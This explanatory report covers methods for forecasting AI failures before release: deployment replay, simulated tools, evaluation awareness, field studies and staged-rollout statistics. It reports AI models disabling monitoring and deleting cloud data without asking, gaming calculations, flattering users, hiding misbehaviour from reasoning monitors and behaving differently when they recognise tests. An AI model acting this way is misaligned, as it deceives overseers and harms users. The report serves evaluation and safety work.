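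Older conversations probably caused less error because the two deployments were so similar. The sample of GPT-5.2 traffic ended on 31 January 2026, the GPT-5.4 sample began on 12 March, and both models served the same product. Traffic still changed over time. In a typical category, a single model's misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week than it changed between models, although OpenAI also altered the models' instructions during those weeks. The researchers now think they should have used only the most recent conversations.

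OpenAI has not yet shown that fixing the environment improves the forecasts. Its July system card reported that rates in replays of GPT-5.5's own traffic still differed from the real rates by a median factor of 1.5. OpenAI had also changed its procedure so much that it could not fairly compare its earlier GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened. Comparing forecasts with real rates after release makes OpenAI accountable for them, but it did not do this for the next model in the series.

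### The search for unknown misbehaviour

The graders can count only the behaviours on their list, so Williams and colleagues used the automated audit to find others. They report that the audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. Calculator hacking was the only significant new misalignment they knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. It was also an easy case, because calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the whole data set, according to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

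After GPT-5.4's release, the audit found nothing new in about 700,000 real conversations. The researchers assumed it would catch any behaviour that occurred at least ten times. A behaviour with a true rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would occur about 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%. The rule of three would give a much lower bound, about 0.4 per 100,000, but it covers only a single behaviour and assumes the audit never misses a case. One successful detection of a common behaviour is weak evidence even for the researchers' weaker assumption.

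### Simulated tools for agents

Replaying an agent's work is harder because its actions depend on systems that change. Suppose a shop replays last Tuesday's refund chats with a new assistant. If the assistant looks up an order in the live database, it will find that the old assistant has already issued the refund. If it can also send money, it may issue the refund again. Rebuilding every system as it stood on Tuesday is often impractical, and letting an untested agent act on live systems risks causing the harm the test is meant to predict.

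To address this, OpenAI had another language model simulate the tools. The company tested this on about 120,000 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. The simulator had access to the original run, including what the real tools had returned. It could also run commands in a copy of the code from that time, and it had a database of past tool calls and responses and read-only access to network services.

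A judge model measured realism by reading the conversation so far and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and trying to pick the real one. A perfect simulation would fool the judge half the time. The simulation fooled it 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% with all of it. OpenAI's later system cards report rates of 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model. Those tests used a newer judge, which may explain the drop.

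A simulated tool response can be convincing but wrong. The simulator can copy the real result when the new agent runs the same command as the old one. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original run helps less when the new agent takes a very different path, and new kinds of misbehaviour may be especially likely on such paths.

The best evidence that the method works for agents comes from GPT-5.6 Sol. Replay suggested that it would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling monitoring, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' use of the model. However, some of the replayed tasks came from employees' use of a nearly finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast did not rely only on an older model's traffic.

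Other companies use simpler simulations. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, tests its customer service agent in simulated conversations. The responses from any tool that depends on changing data are made up. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the tests have caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. Nubank uses them to reject bad versions early but still bases its release decisions on results with real customers.

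### Whether the model can tell that it is in a test

A test can mislead if the model recognises it as a test and behaves better than it would in real use. OpenAI researchers wrote in March 2026 that this evaluation awareness had already affected the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend.

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each conversation and judged whether it came from a test. Monitoring models searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for any reasoning about how others would grade or oversee it.

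| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The judge mostly relied on obvious clues in the traditional tests, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests often involved homework or users trying out the model's abilities.

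The Decoder's news report on the study, *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, says the model doesn't realise it is being tested, which goes further than the evidence. The measurements show that replay adds few obvious clues, so if GPT-5.2 behaves better whenever it suspects a test, this should affect replayed and real conversations about equally, and the forecast should hold. But similar overall rates do not prove that the model can't tell the two apart, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

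The study also did not measure how much awareness of being tested changes behaviour. Researchers would have to give a model the same task with and without signs of a test and compare what it does. Monitoring models rated how much reasoning about oversight affected decisions, with average scores between 50 and 73 out of 100 in the alignment tests and below 0.1 in real conversations, but these scores are one model's interpretation of another's reasoning. The near-100% recognition rate is a good reason to distrust traditional tests, but it does not show that GPT-5.2 behaved worse after release.

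A low average rate of mentioning tests may also hide a higher rate in the conversations that matter most. In the comments on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a reader asked what makes a model mention tests during a replay. The reply listed tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that had changed since the model last read it. Williams and colleagues say unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour too, so suspicion and misbehaviour may tend to occur in the same conversations.

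Newer models mention being tested more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, a reduction of 53% (the counts are small, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%). But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI gives the comparison with the original traffic little weight because several models produced that traffic. That is reasonable, but it leaves open how often Astra would mention being tested in real traffic.

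OpenAI repeated the comparison using only the tasks in which neither model mentioned a test, and Astra still received about 57% fewer severe flags. This rules out stated awareness of being tested as the explanation, but the models may have been aware without saying so. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs of awareness in 41% to 51% of Astra's runs on its own tests, depending on how long the model reasoned. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour on those tests were not substantial evidence of either alignment or misalignment. GPT-6.2 Astra continued the trend, showing more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a critical review of that model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, so he sees similar scores for a newer model as a sign of regression.

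### A public substitute for private traffic

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's traffic because it is private, so Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested a public substitute. WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, collected by offering users free access to two older OpenAI models in exchange for permission to publish their chats. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three newer models. The resulting forecasts of how often the models would misbehave were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

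WildChat works surprisingly well for a set of conversations that are two or three years old. In the companion post *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) reported that it even triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to the real rate, although the models in the original chats did not have this fault. The method did much worse on six behaviours linked to agents, such as lying about tools or falsely promising to work in the background. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting, so they are a poor source of long tasks that use many tools.

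Outsiders face a second obstacle, which is that developers generally don't publish their models' full reasoning. When graders could not see the reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The error grew more for some behaviours. Sheahan and Carroll found that it roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to spot without knowing how sure the model was.

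Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judging which replies were misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated alignment test, and for those the WildChat and Petri rankings agreed almost perfectly. Sheahan and Carroll say their judge may favour other OpenAI models. A second judge produced nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model. They also warn that both methods may mostly reflect common faults, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence about rare and dangerous ones.

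### Rare failures, new abilities and self-grading

Replay can find only failures that occur in the sample. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million of them. OpenAI says its experiments are practical only for behaviours that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations likely to cause trouble and then correcting for the biased sample. They also cite work by Jones and colleagues on forecasting rare failures, but tested neither approach.

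A larger sample of old chats would still lack the requests that users have yet to make. If the shop's new assistant can change delivery addresses and the old one could not, few of the old chats will test that ability. Users may also give a more capable model longer and riskier tasks. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after incidents that its existing tests had not prevented. It then turned the failures into new tests, and said that a useful evaluation should match the mix and length of real tasks.

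The graders make mistakes, and comparing a forecast with the rate measured after release does not reveal them. If a grader misses 30% of fabricated facts both in the replay and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly while both are 30% too low. OpenAI's researchers used graders that the company had already validated, but every label came from an OpenAI model judging other OpenAI models.

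Some graders also depend on what a model writes in its chain of thought. In its GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal its misbehaviour there. The monitor that counted 34 severe flags for Astra and 73 for Sol judged misalignment from that reasoning, so part of the drop may be misbehaviour that Astra's reasoning didn't reveal. OpenAI argues that many of the most destructive actions would be obvious without the reasoning, which makes the monitor less likely to miss deleted data than subtle deception.

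The evidence that replay can predict misbehaviour after release comes almost entirely from OpenAI, and the only blind comparison covers one model over two weeks. As of early December 2026, no outside group appears to have published a replication using another company's private traffic.

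## Field studies and post-mortems of failures that tests had missed

Most public evidence about failures that tests missed comes from outside researchers who measure a deployed system, or from post-mortems, in which the company that runs the system explains what went wrong and why. One such report can prove that a particular kind of failure can happen, but even many reports can't show how often it happens, because companies choose which failures to investigate and publish, and unnoticed failures go unreported.

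The cases here have four causes. The patients, or the definition of a correct answer, may differ from those in the test. Users may work in worse conditions than the testers did. The test may not score the aspect of performance that goes wrong. Finally, the fault may be in the software around the model, which the test bypasses or barely exercises.

### Different patients and different labels

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and it is a leading cause of death in American hospitals. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Epic developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic and University of Colorado Health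 reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Hundreds of hospitals adopted a proprietary model for predicting sepsis. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked its scores against the records of 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. About 70 of every 1,000 hospitalizations involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in about 180, including only about 23 of the 70 with sepsis, and missed the other 47. Clinicians had already recognised most of the 23. The model caught only about 5 of the 70 sepsis cases (7%) that clinicians had missed.

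Part of the gap came from the labels, because Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, while the Michigan team used a clinical definition. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that billing codes alone were imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model that uses the order can score well on old records without giving the doctor any new information.

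Other hospitals got very different results from the same model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range. It is unclear how much of this spread came from differences between patients, because the studies may also have differed in how they defined sepsis and scored the alerts.

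Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, each hospital trains it on local data, using the clinical definition Sepsis-3 instead of billing codes to identify sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran in shadow mode, scoring the same patients silently. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, so this time its figures were consistent with the results at the health systems.

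The new version's results still varied a lot between sites.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

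All four sites used the same definition of sepsis and the same scoring method, so differences in labels can't easily explain the variation. The researchers think the model is better at detecting infections that patients arrive with than those that begin in hospital, and that sepsis is harder to predict in the complicated patients at large referral centres. The thresholds don't transfer between sites either. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer.

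The last row of the table affects how to read the others. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. A threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases therefore catches only about 42% of the total (0.60 × 0.70).

Michigan's 13% also depends on how alerts are scored. An alert counts as correct if the patient develops sepsis at any later point in the stay. If every score above the threshold counts separately, and sepsis must follow within four hours, the figure drops to about 2% for the same model and patients. The clinical definition of sepsis includes only patients who received antibiotics and a laboratory culture, so a case that nobody treated is recorded as no sepsis.

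By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic. More than 100 health care organizations were still using the original.

### Worse working conditions

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only about 200 retina specialists. Google developed a system that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage caused by diabetes that can lead to blindness. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) tested the system on photographs from 7,517 patients in the country's national screening programme. The system detected 97% of the images that showed at least moderate disease, compared with 74% for the programme's own graders, and wrongly flagged 4% of the others, compared with 2% for the graders.

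These figures exclude 4,595 of 29,943 images (15%) that the system, the local grader or both judged too poor to grade. The researchers warned that this exclusion may have inflated the results. As a shortcut in labelling, specialists had also mostly reviewed images on which the system and the grader disagreed. When the researchers corrected for this, their estimate of the system's detection rate fell from 97% to 86%, and their estimate for the graders fell to 61%.

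For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses who used Google's system for detecting diabetic blindness at eleven Thai clinics. They found that the system required better images than the clinics could always take. According to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, nurses often had to photograph dozens of patients quickly in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Staff told patients whose images were rejected to come back another day, which could mean losing another day's work. Each image also took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, and the internet connection sometimes failed, so clinics could screen fewer people.

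The quality requirement helps keep the system accurate on the images it accepts. The 2019 test left rejected images out of the calculation, but in a clinic, a patient whose image was rejected went home without a result. If a fifth of patients get no reading and the system detects 97% of disease in the rest, it detects only about 78% of all disease at the first visit, assuming disease is equally common in both groups. A test that reported the share of patients who got a correct result, counting rejections as failures, would have given clinics a better idea of what to expect.

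Later results suggest that the system's diagnoses remained accurate in the field. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system detected 91.4% of the cases that threatened vision, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked every image as a precaution. Its false alarm rate was about the same as theirs. In this study, an unreadable image was a reason to refer the patient.

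The best evidence comes from India, where the system has screened more than 600,000 people. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of images drawn at random about once a quarter from January 2019 to July 2023. In a sample of 4,537 patients, the system identified 97.0% of severe cases and correctly ruled out severe disease in 96.4% of the others. It rated the few severe cases it missed as moderate, which still led to a referral, so none of the 146 patients with severe disease went without one. By the rule of three, zero missed referrals in 146 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. The audit used only images on which three graders could agree, which may have removed some of the hardest cases.

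The system still rejected many images in India. It marked 20.9% as ungradable, compared with 13.1% for the human graders, and the system's share was 32.5% among people over 60. Brant and colleagues explain that the developers set the image-quality requirement high to protect the accuracy of the diagnosis. The clinics reduced the harm by taking up to three photographs of each eye, using drops to widen the pupil if these failed, and referring anyone whose images were still unreadable.

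Changed conditions can also make the diagnosis itself much worse. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* describes a test of a different product, whose developers had used hospital photographs of widened pupils. Field workers in India went house to house with handheld cameras and photographed 20,489 eyes without using drops to widen the pupils. The product identified only 63% of the eyes that needed a referral, and only 30% of the eyes it flagged needed one.

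### A quality that nobody scored

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of the decision to release the update.

OpenAI had tested the update in four ways. It ran evaluation sets for mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Its safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, but also some high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff chatted with the model to judge how it behaved. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old version.

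The evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as a problem. OpenAI's release process didn't test for sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than a few experts' vague feeling and released the update.

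The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces the company's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

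The A/B test was little help because users' approval was part of both the training signal and the test. If people tend to reward a model for agreeing with them, training on their ratings makes the model more agreeable, and the same bias then raises its score in the A/B test. A test with a hundred times as many users would have measured their approval more precisely but still missed the problem. The expert testers were the only check that didn't rely on what OpenAI had already decided to measure.

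OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days after the release, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that behaviour problems could block a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before launch.

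A sycophancy test will catch the next sycophantic model, but not a problem that nobody has thought to measure. OpenAI later tried to address this with an automated audit for misbehaviour it wasn't already tracking. OpenAI also wrote that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. A flattering answer does more harm there than in response to a question about spreadsheets.

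### Faults in the software around the model

Users interact with a language model through other software, which chooses a server for each request, assembles the conversation and turns the model's calculations into text. A fault in any of this software can make a good model look worse. Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of such faults.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers August and early September 2025. The first bug began on 5 August. It sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for very long conversations, and the replies got worse. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests among its servers made the bug much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period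 had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some users were affected much more than others because a user who reached a wrong server was likely to stay on it.

The second bug began on 25 August and occasionally made the model produce text that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English reply or obvious errors in code. The third appeared when engineers removed a workaround from December 2024, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. The workaround had been hiding a fault in the fast approximate method Anthropic used to find the most probable candidates for each word, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The fault came and went depending on unrelated details, including whether debugging tools were switched on.

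Anthropic had run its usual benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks and released changes to small groups first. It said its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, and that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. As a rough illustration, suppose a model normally passes 80% of a 1,000-case test. With a fresh sample of cases, its score typically moves by about 1.3 percentage points by chance. When the first bug affected 0.8% of requests, it would have lowered the score by only about 0.6 points, even if it ruined every reply it touched.

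With 16% of requests affected, the same calculation gives a drop of about 13 points, which would be obvious. But a test can detect a routing fault only if its requests go through the same routing as users' requests. Anthropic's main changes were to develop evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and to run these evaluations continuously on its production systems.

Users began complaining in early August, before the evaluations had detected a problem, but Anthropic couldn't tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback until late that month. The three bugs overlapped and had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed contradictory. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, making the bugs harder to reproduce. Anthropic fixed the routing bug on 4 September, a month after it appeared, and took up to two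 more weeks to extend the fix to every platform.

The following spring, Fortune (2026) reported that users of Claude Code were cancelling their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks." Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three product changes, none of which altered the models.

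On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering, because long waits made the program look frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits for most tasks, but it misjudged which users would prefer. It reversed the change on 7 April.

The second change was meant to save money for users who returned to a session after more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once. Because of a bug, it deleted the reasoning again on every later turn, so the model had less and less record of why it had done things. Users saw it forget, repeat itself and make odd choices. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic's own use of the product. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments, one of them running only inside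 the company, made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, fixed it on 10 April, and said that more of its staff would use exactly the public version.

The third change, on 16 April, told the model to write no more than 25 words between actions and, in most cases, no more than 100 in its final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed Claude Code's standing instructions line by line and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these, which could have revealed the fault before release but hadn't been included in the earlier testing, showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the word limits on 20 April and now runs a broad set of evaluations on every change to the standing instructions.

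Anthropic finds failures that return errors much faster than failures that only make replies worse. On 16 June 2026, about 10% of requests to several Claude models failed with an error. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) shows that the company posted its first public notice six minutes after the failures began and resolved them in about two hours. The routing bug of 2025 affected a larger share of Sonnet 4 requests at its peak, but every affected user got a reply, so Anthropic had no error messages from which to detect the drop in quality.

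Pandey and Singh (2026), in *Failure Atlas*, distinguish loud from silent failures in gateways, which are programs that pass requests from an application to models from several companies. In a loud failure, the gateway crashes or returns an error, and ordinary monitoring raises an alarm. In a silent failure, the gateway reports success but has damaged the content.

One of their silent failures happened in a stress test of a gateway they had built, which kept the histories of all conversations in a shared store. The gateway preserved the conversations' content almost perfectly when five ran at once, but only about 28% of it when 100 did. Simultaneous requests overwrote one another's histories, and the model answered with pieces of other people's conversations. The gateway reported success every time. A test with only a few simultaneous users would have missed the problem.

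The other silent failure, documented in a public bug report, occurred in LiteLLM, a widely used gateway. When a model made two tool requests at once, such as to open two files, the gateway gave both the same number. The application then joined them into one meaningless instruction and saved it in the conversation. An error appeared only on the next turn, and it looked like a network problem.

Pandey and Singh conclude that the most severe failures are silent. Their catalogue is too small to support this. It has only five entries, of which three are loud and two come from their own stress tests, and it has no data on frequency. They argue more convincingly that such records mislead because monitoring detects loud failures, which engineers then fix and document, while silent ones are missing from bug reports whether or not they are common. The catalogue also excluded general complaints that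 a model had got worse, because Pandey and Singh accepted only failures with a specific description and a fully explained cause. Both of Anthropic's investigations began with such complaints.

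## How a staged rollout turns logged errors into a decision

Because tests miss some failures, a cautious deployer widens a system's use in steps and uses the errors logged at each step to decide whether to take the next. Suppose the online shop's staff decide all 4,000 refund requests it receives each day, and the shop wants the assistant to take over most of the work. The stages below are in a common order, though companies often merge or skip some.

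### The stages

In shadow mode, the assistant reads live requests and logs what it would have done, alongside what staff actually decided. Its errors can't harm customers as long as it can't send money or change orders, although it still handles private data. When the two decisions differ, the staff member may be the one who is wrong, so someone has to judge each case. If both are wrong in the same way, the log shows no disagreement. Customers see only the staff's replies, so the log can't show how they would have responded to the assistant.

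The shop then gives the assistant to a small random share of customers, which engineers call a canary release. With 5% of customers, the assistant handles 200 requests a day. The log now includes their replies and complaints and the results of real tool calls, and the other 95% of customers serve as a comparison group. Errors can now harm customers, but a fault that spoils every refund affects 200 of them a day instead of 4,000. A small canary release is poor at finding rare faults. A fault that affects 1 refund in 10,000 would turn up about once in 50 days.

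Next, the assistant serves all customers, but a clerk approves each refund before it is paid. A careful shop does this during the canary release too. The log should record the assistant's original proposal as well as the final decision, or it won't show the errors that clerks corrected. It should also record how long each approval took, as a sign of whether clerks read the cases, since errors they miss still reach customers.

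The shop then replaces approval with random audit. If staff check 5% of decisions, they audit 2,000 of the 40,000 the assistant makes in ten days. An assistant with an error rate of 0.5% would make about 200 errors in that time, and the audit would include about ten of them. The audit measures the error rate but prevents very little harm. This may be acceptable when the assistant wrongly refuses a refund, because the shop can still pay it, but money sent to a fraudster is probably gone.

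In the last stage, staff review only the cases the assistant escalates, so the log contains human verdicts on only those cases. If the assistant is confident in a wrong answer, that answer goes straight to the customer.

### What a gate has to specify

The shop has to choose whether to measure errors per message or per conversation. If 2,000 conversations contain 20,000 messages and ten messages are wrong, each in a different conversation, the error rate is 0.05% per message but 0.5% per conversation. Conversations are the better unit here because messages in the same conversation are not independent, and a customer cares about how the whole conversation turns out.

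The gate also has to separate errors by severity, because a clumsy explanation, a wrongly refused $30 refund and a leaked home address should not count equally. The shop might allow 0.5% of refunds to be wrong but no leaks at all. By the rule of three, even 2,000 cases without a leak are compatible with a leak rate of about one in 670. Passing the gate therefore can't show that leaks are very rare, so the shop should also restrict which customer records the assistant can open.

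Suppose the limit for wrong refunds is 0.5%, and the shop requires the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound to be below it. For k errors in n cases, the bound is the error rate p at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing k errors or fewer:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases from n. The table gives the results for 2,000 cases.

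| Errors | Observed rate | Upper bound | Below 0.5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.15% | Yes |
| 2 | 0.10% | 0.31% | Yes |
| 4 | 0.20% | 0.46% | Yes |
| 5 | 0.25% | 0.53% | No |
| 6 | 0.30% | 0.59% | No |

An assistant with six errors fails, although its observed rate of 0.3% is well under the limit. It may be good enough, but 2,000 cases are too few to establish this. The gate is deliberately strict, so an assistant whose true error rate is exactly 0.5% would pass only about 3% of the time. One with a true rate of 0.1% would pass 95% of the time, but one with a rate of 0.3%, which also meets the limit, would pass only 29% of the time. To give that assistant an 80% chance of passing, the shop would need about 6,600 cases. Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals uses a gate of 250 cases, which can show at best that the error rate is below about 1.2%.

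Instead of setting a fixed limit, the shop could require the assistant to do as well as its clerks. This is often fairer, since clerks also make mistakes, but the shop then has to estimate two error rates. If both rates are really 0.3%, the shop needs roughly 9,000 decisions each from the assistant and the clerks to have an 80% chance of ruling out that the assistant's rate is 0.2 percentage points higher. The same reviewers should judge both sets without knowing who made each decision.

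An overall error rate can hide a bad result on one kind of case. Suppose all four errors in the passing record came from 200 requests involving closed bank accounts. The assistant got 2% of those wrong, with an upper bound of about 4.5%, and made no errors in the other 1,800. With separate gates, the shop can reduce review of ordinary refunds while still requiring approval for those involving closed accounts. But each kind of case then needs its own record, with at least 600 error-free cases to get the upper bound below 0.5%. More gates also make it more likely that at least one kind of case passes by luck. If ten kinds of case each had a 5% chance of passing wrongly, there would be a 40% chance that at least one did.

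### Conditions for rollback

The shop should decide in advance what will make it restore the earlier level of review. One leaked address might be enough. For ordinary errors, it might go back to full approval after ten errors in any 1,000 audited refunds. A given block of 1,000 has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching that threshold if the assistant's true error rate is 0.3%, and a chance above 99% if the rate has risen to 2%.

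At 200 audits a day, though, a block takes five days to fill, and an assistant with a 2% error rate would make about 400 errors in that time. The shop therefore also needs faster signals, such as a jump in complaints or in the total amount refunded. These are less reliable, but a false alarm takes only some extra staff time, so it makes sense to require less evidence to return to an earlier stage than to advance to the next. The shop must also keep enough trained clerks to resume the work.

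### Checking every day

The 3% chance of a false approval assumes that the shop checks once, after 2,000 cases. Suppose it instead calculates the bound every evening of the ten-day canary release and stops as soon as the assistant passes. The assistant can first pass on day three, if all 600 cases so far are clean. If the true error rate is 0.5%, the chance of approval by day ten rises to about 10%, because each evening gives the assistant another opportunity to pass by luck. If the shop kept checking indefinitely, an assistant with that error rate would eventually pass.

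A simple correction is to set the number of checks in advance and make each one stricter. With ten checks, using a 99.5% confidence bound at each keeps the total chance of a false approval below 5%. Sequential tests, developed during the Second World War, allow a check after every case.

One such test compares the hypothesis that the error rate is 0.5% with the hypothesis that it is 0.1%. The shop keeps a running score that starts at 1. It multiplies the score by 0.999/0.995, or about 1.004, after each correct decision, and by 0.001/0.005, or 0.2, after each error. Each factor is the probability of that result at a 0.1% error rate divided by its probability at a 0.5% error rate. The shop approves the assistant if the score reaches 20. If the true error rate is 0.5% or higher, the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the shop checks it.

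An assistant with no errors passes this test after 747 cases, and each error adds about 400 more. With four errors it needs about 2,350 cases, compared with about 1,830 under the fixed bound. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.1% would pass after about 1,250 cases on average, so the shop may still finish early. However, the test suits very good assistants, and one with a true error rate of 0.3% has about a 50% chance of never passing. A shop that expects such a rate should set the test's alternative rate higher than 0.1% and accept a longer trial.

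Repairs raise the same problem. If a shop fails the gate, adjusts the assistant and tries again until it passes, each attempt gives it another chance to pass by luck, even if it checks the results only once per attempt.

### Autonomy by confidence

The shop can automate some refunds by letting the assistant decide the cases with the highest confidence scores and escalating the rest. The scores can come from the assistant or from another model that evaluates its decisions. Staff label a set of decisions as correct or incorrect, sort them by score, and calculate the error rate above each possible cutoff. The table uses invented results for 10,000 reviewed decisions.

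| Share the assistant decides | Errors in that share | Error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident 50% | 5 | 0.10% | 0.21% |
| 70% | 14 | 0.20% | 0.31% |
| 80% | 24 | 0.30% | 0.42% |
| 90% | 45 | 0.50% | 0.64% |
| 100% | 100 | 1.00% | 1.18% |

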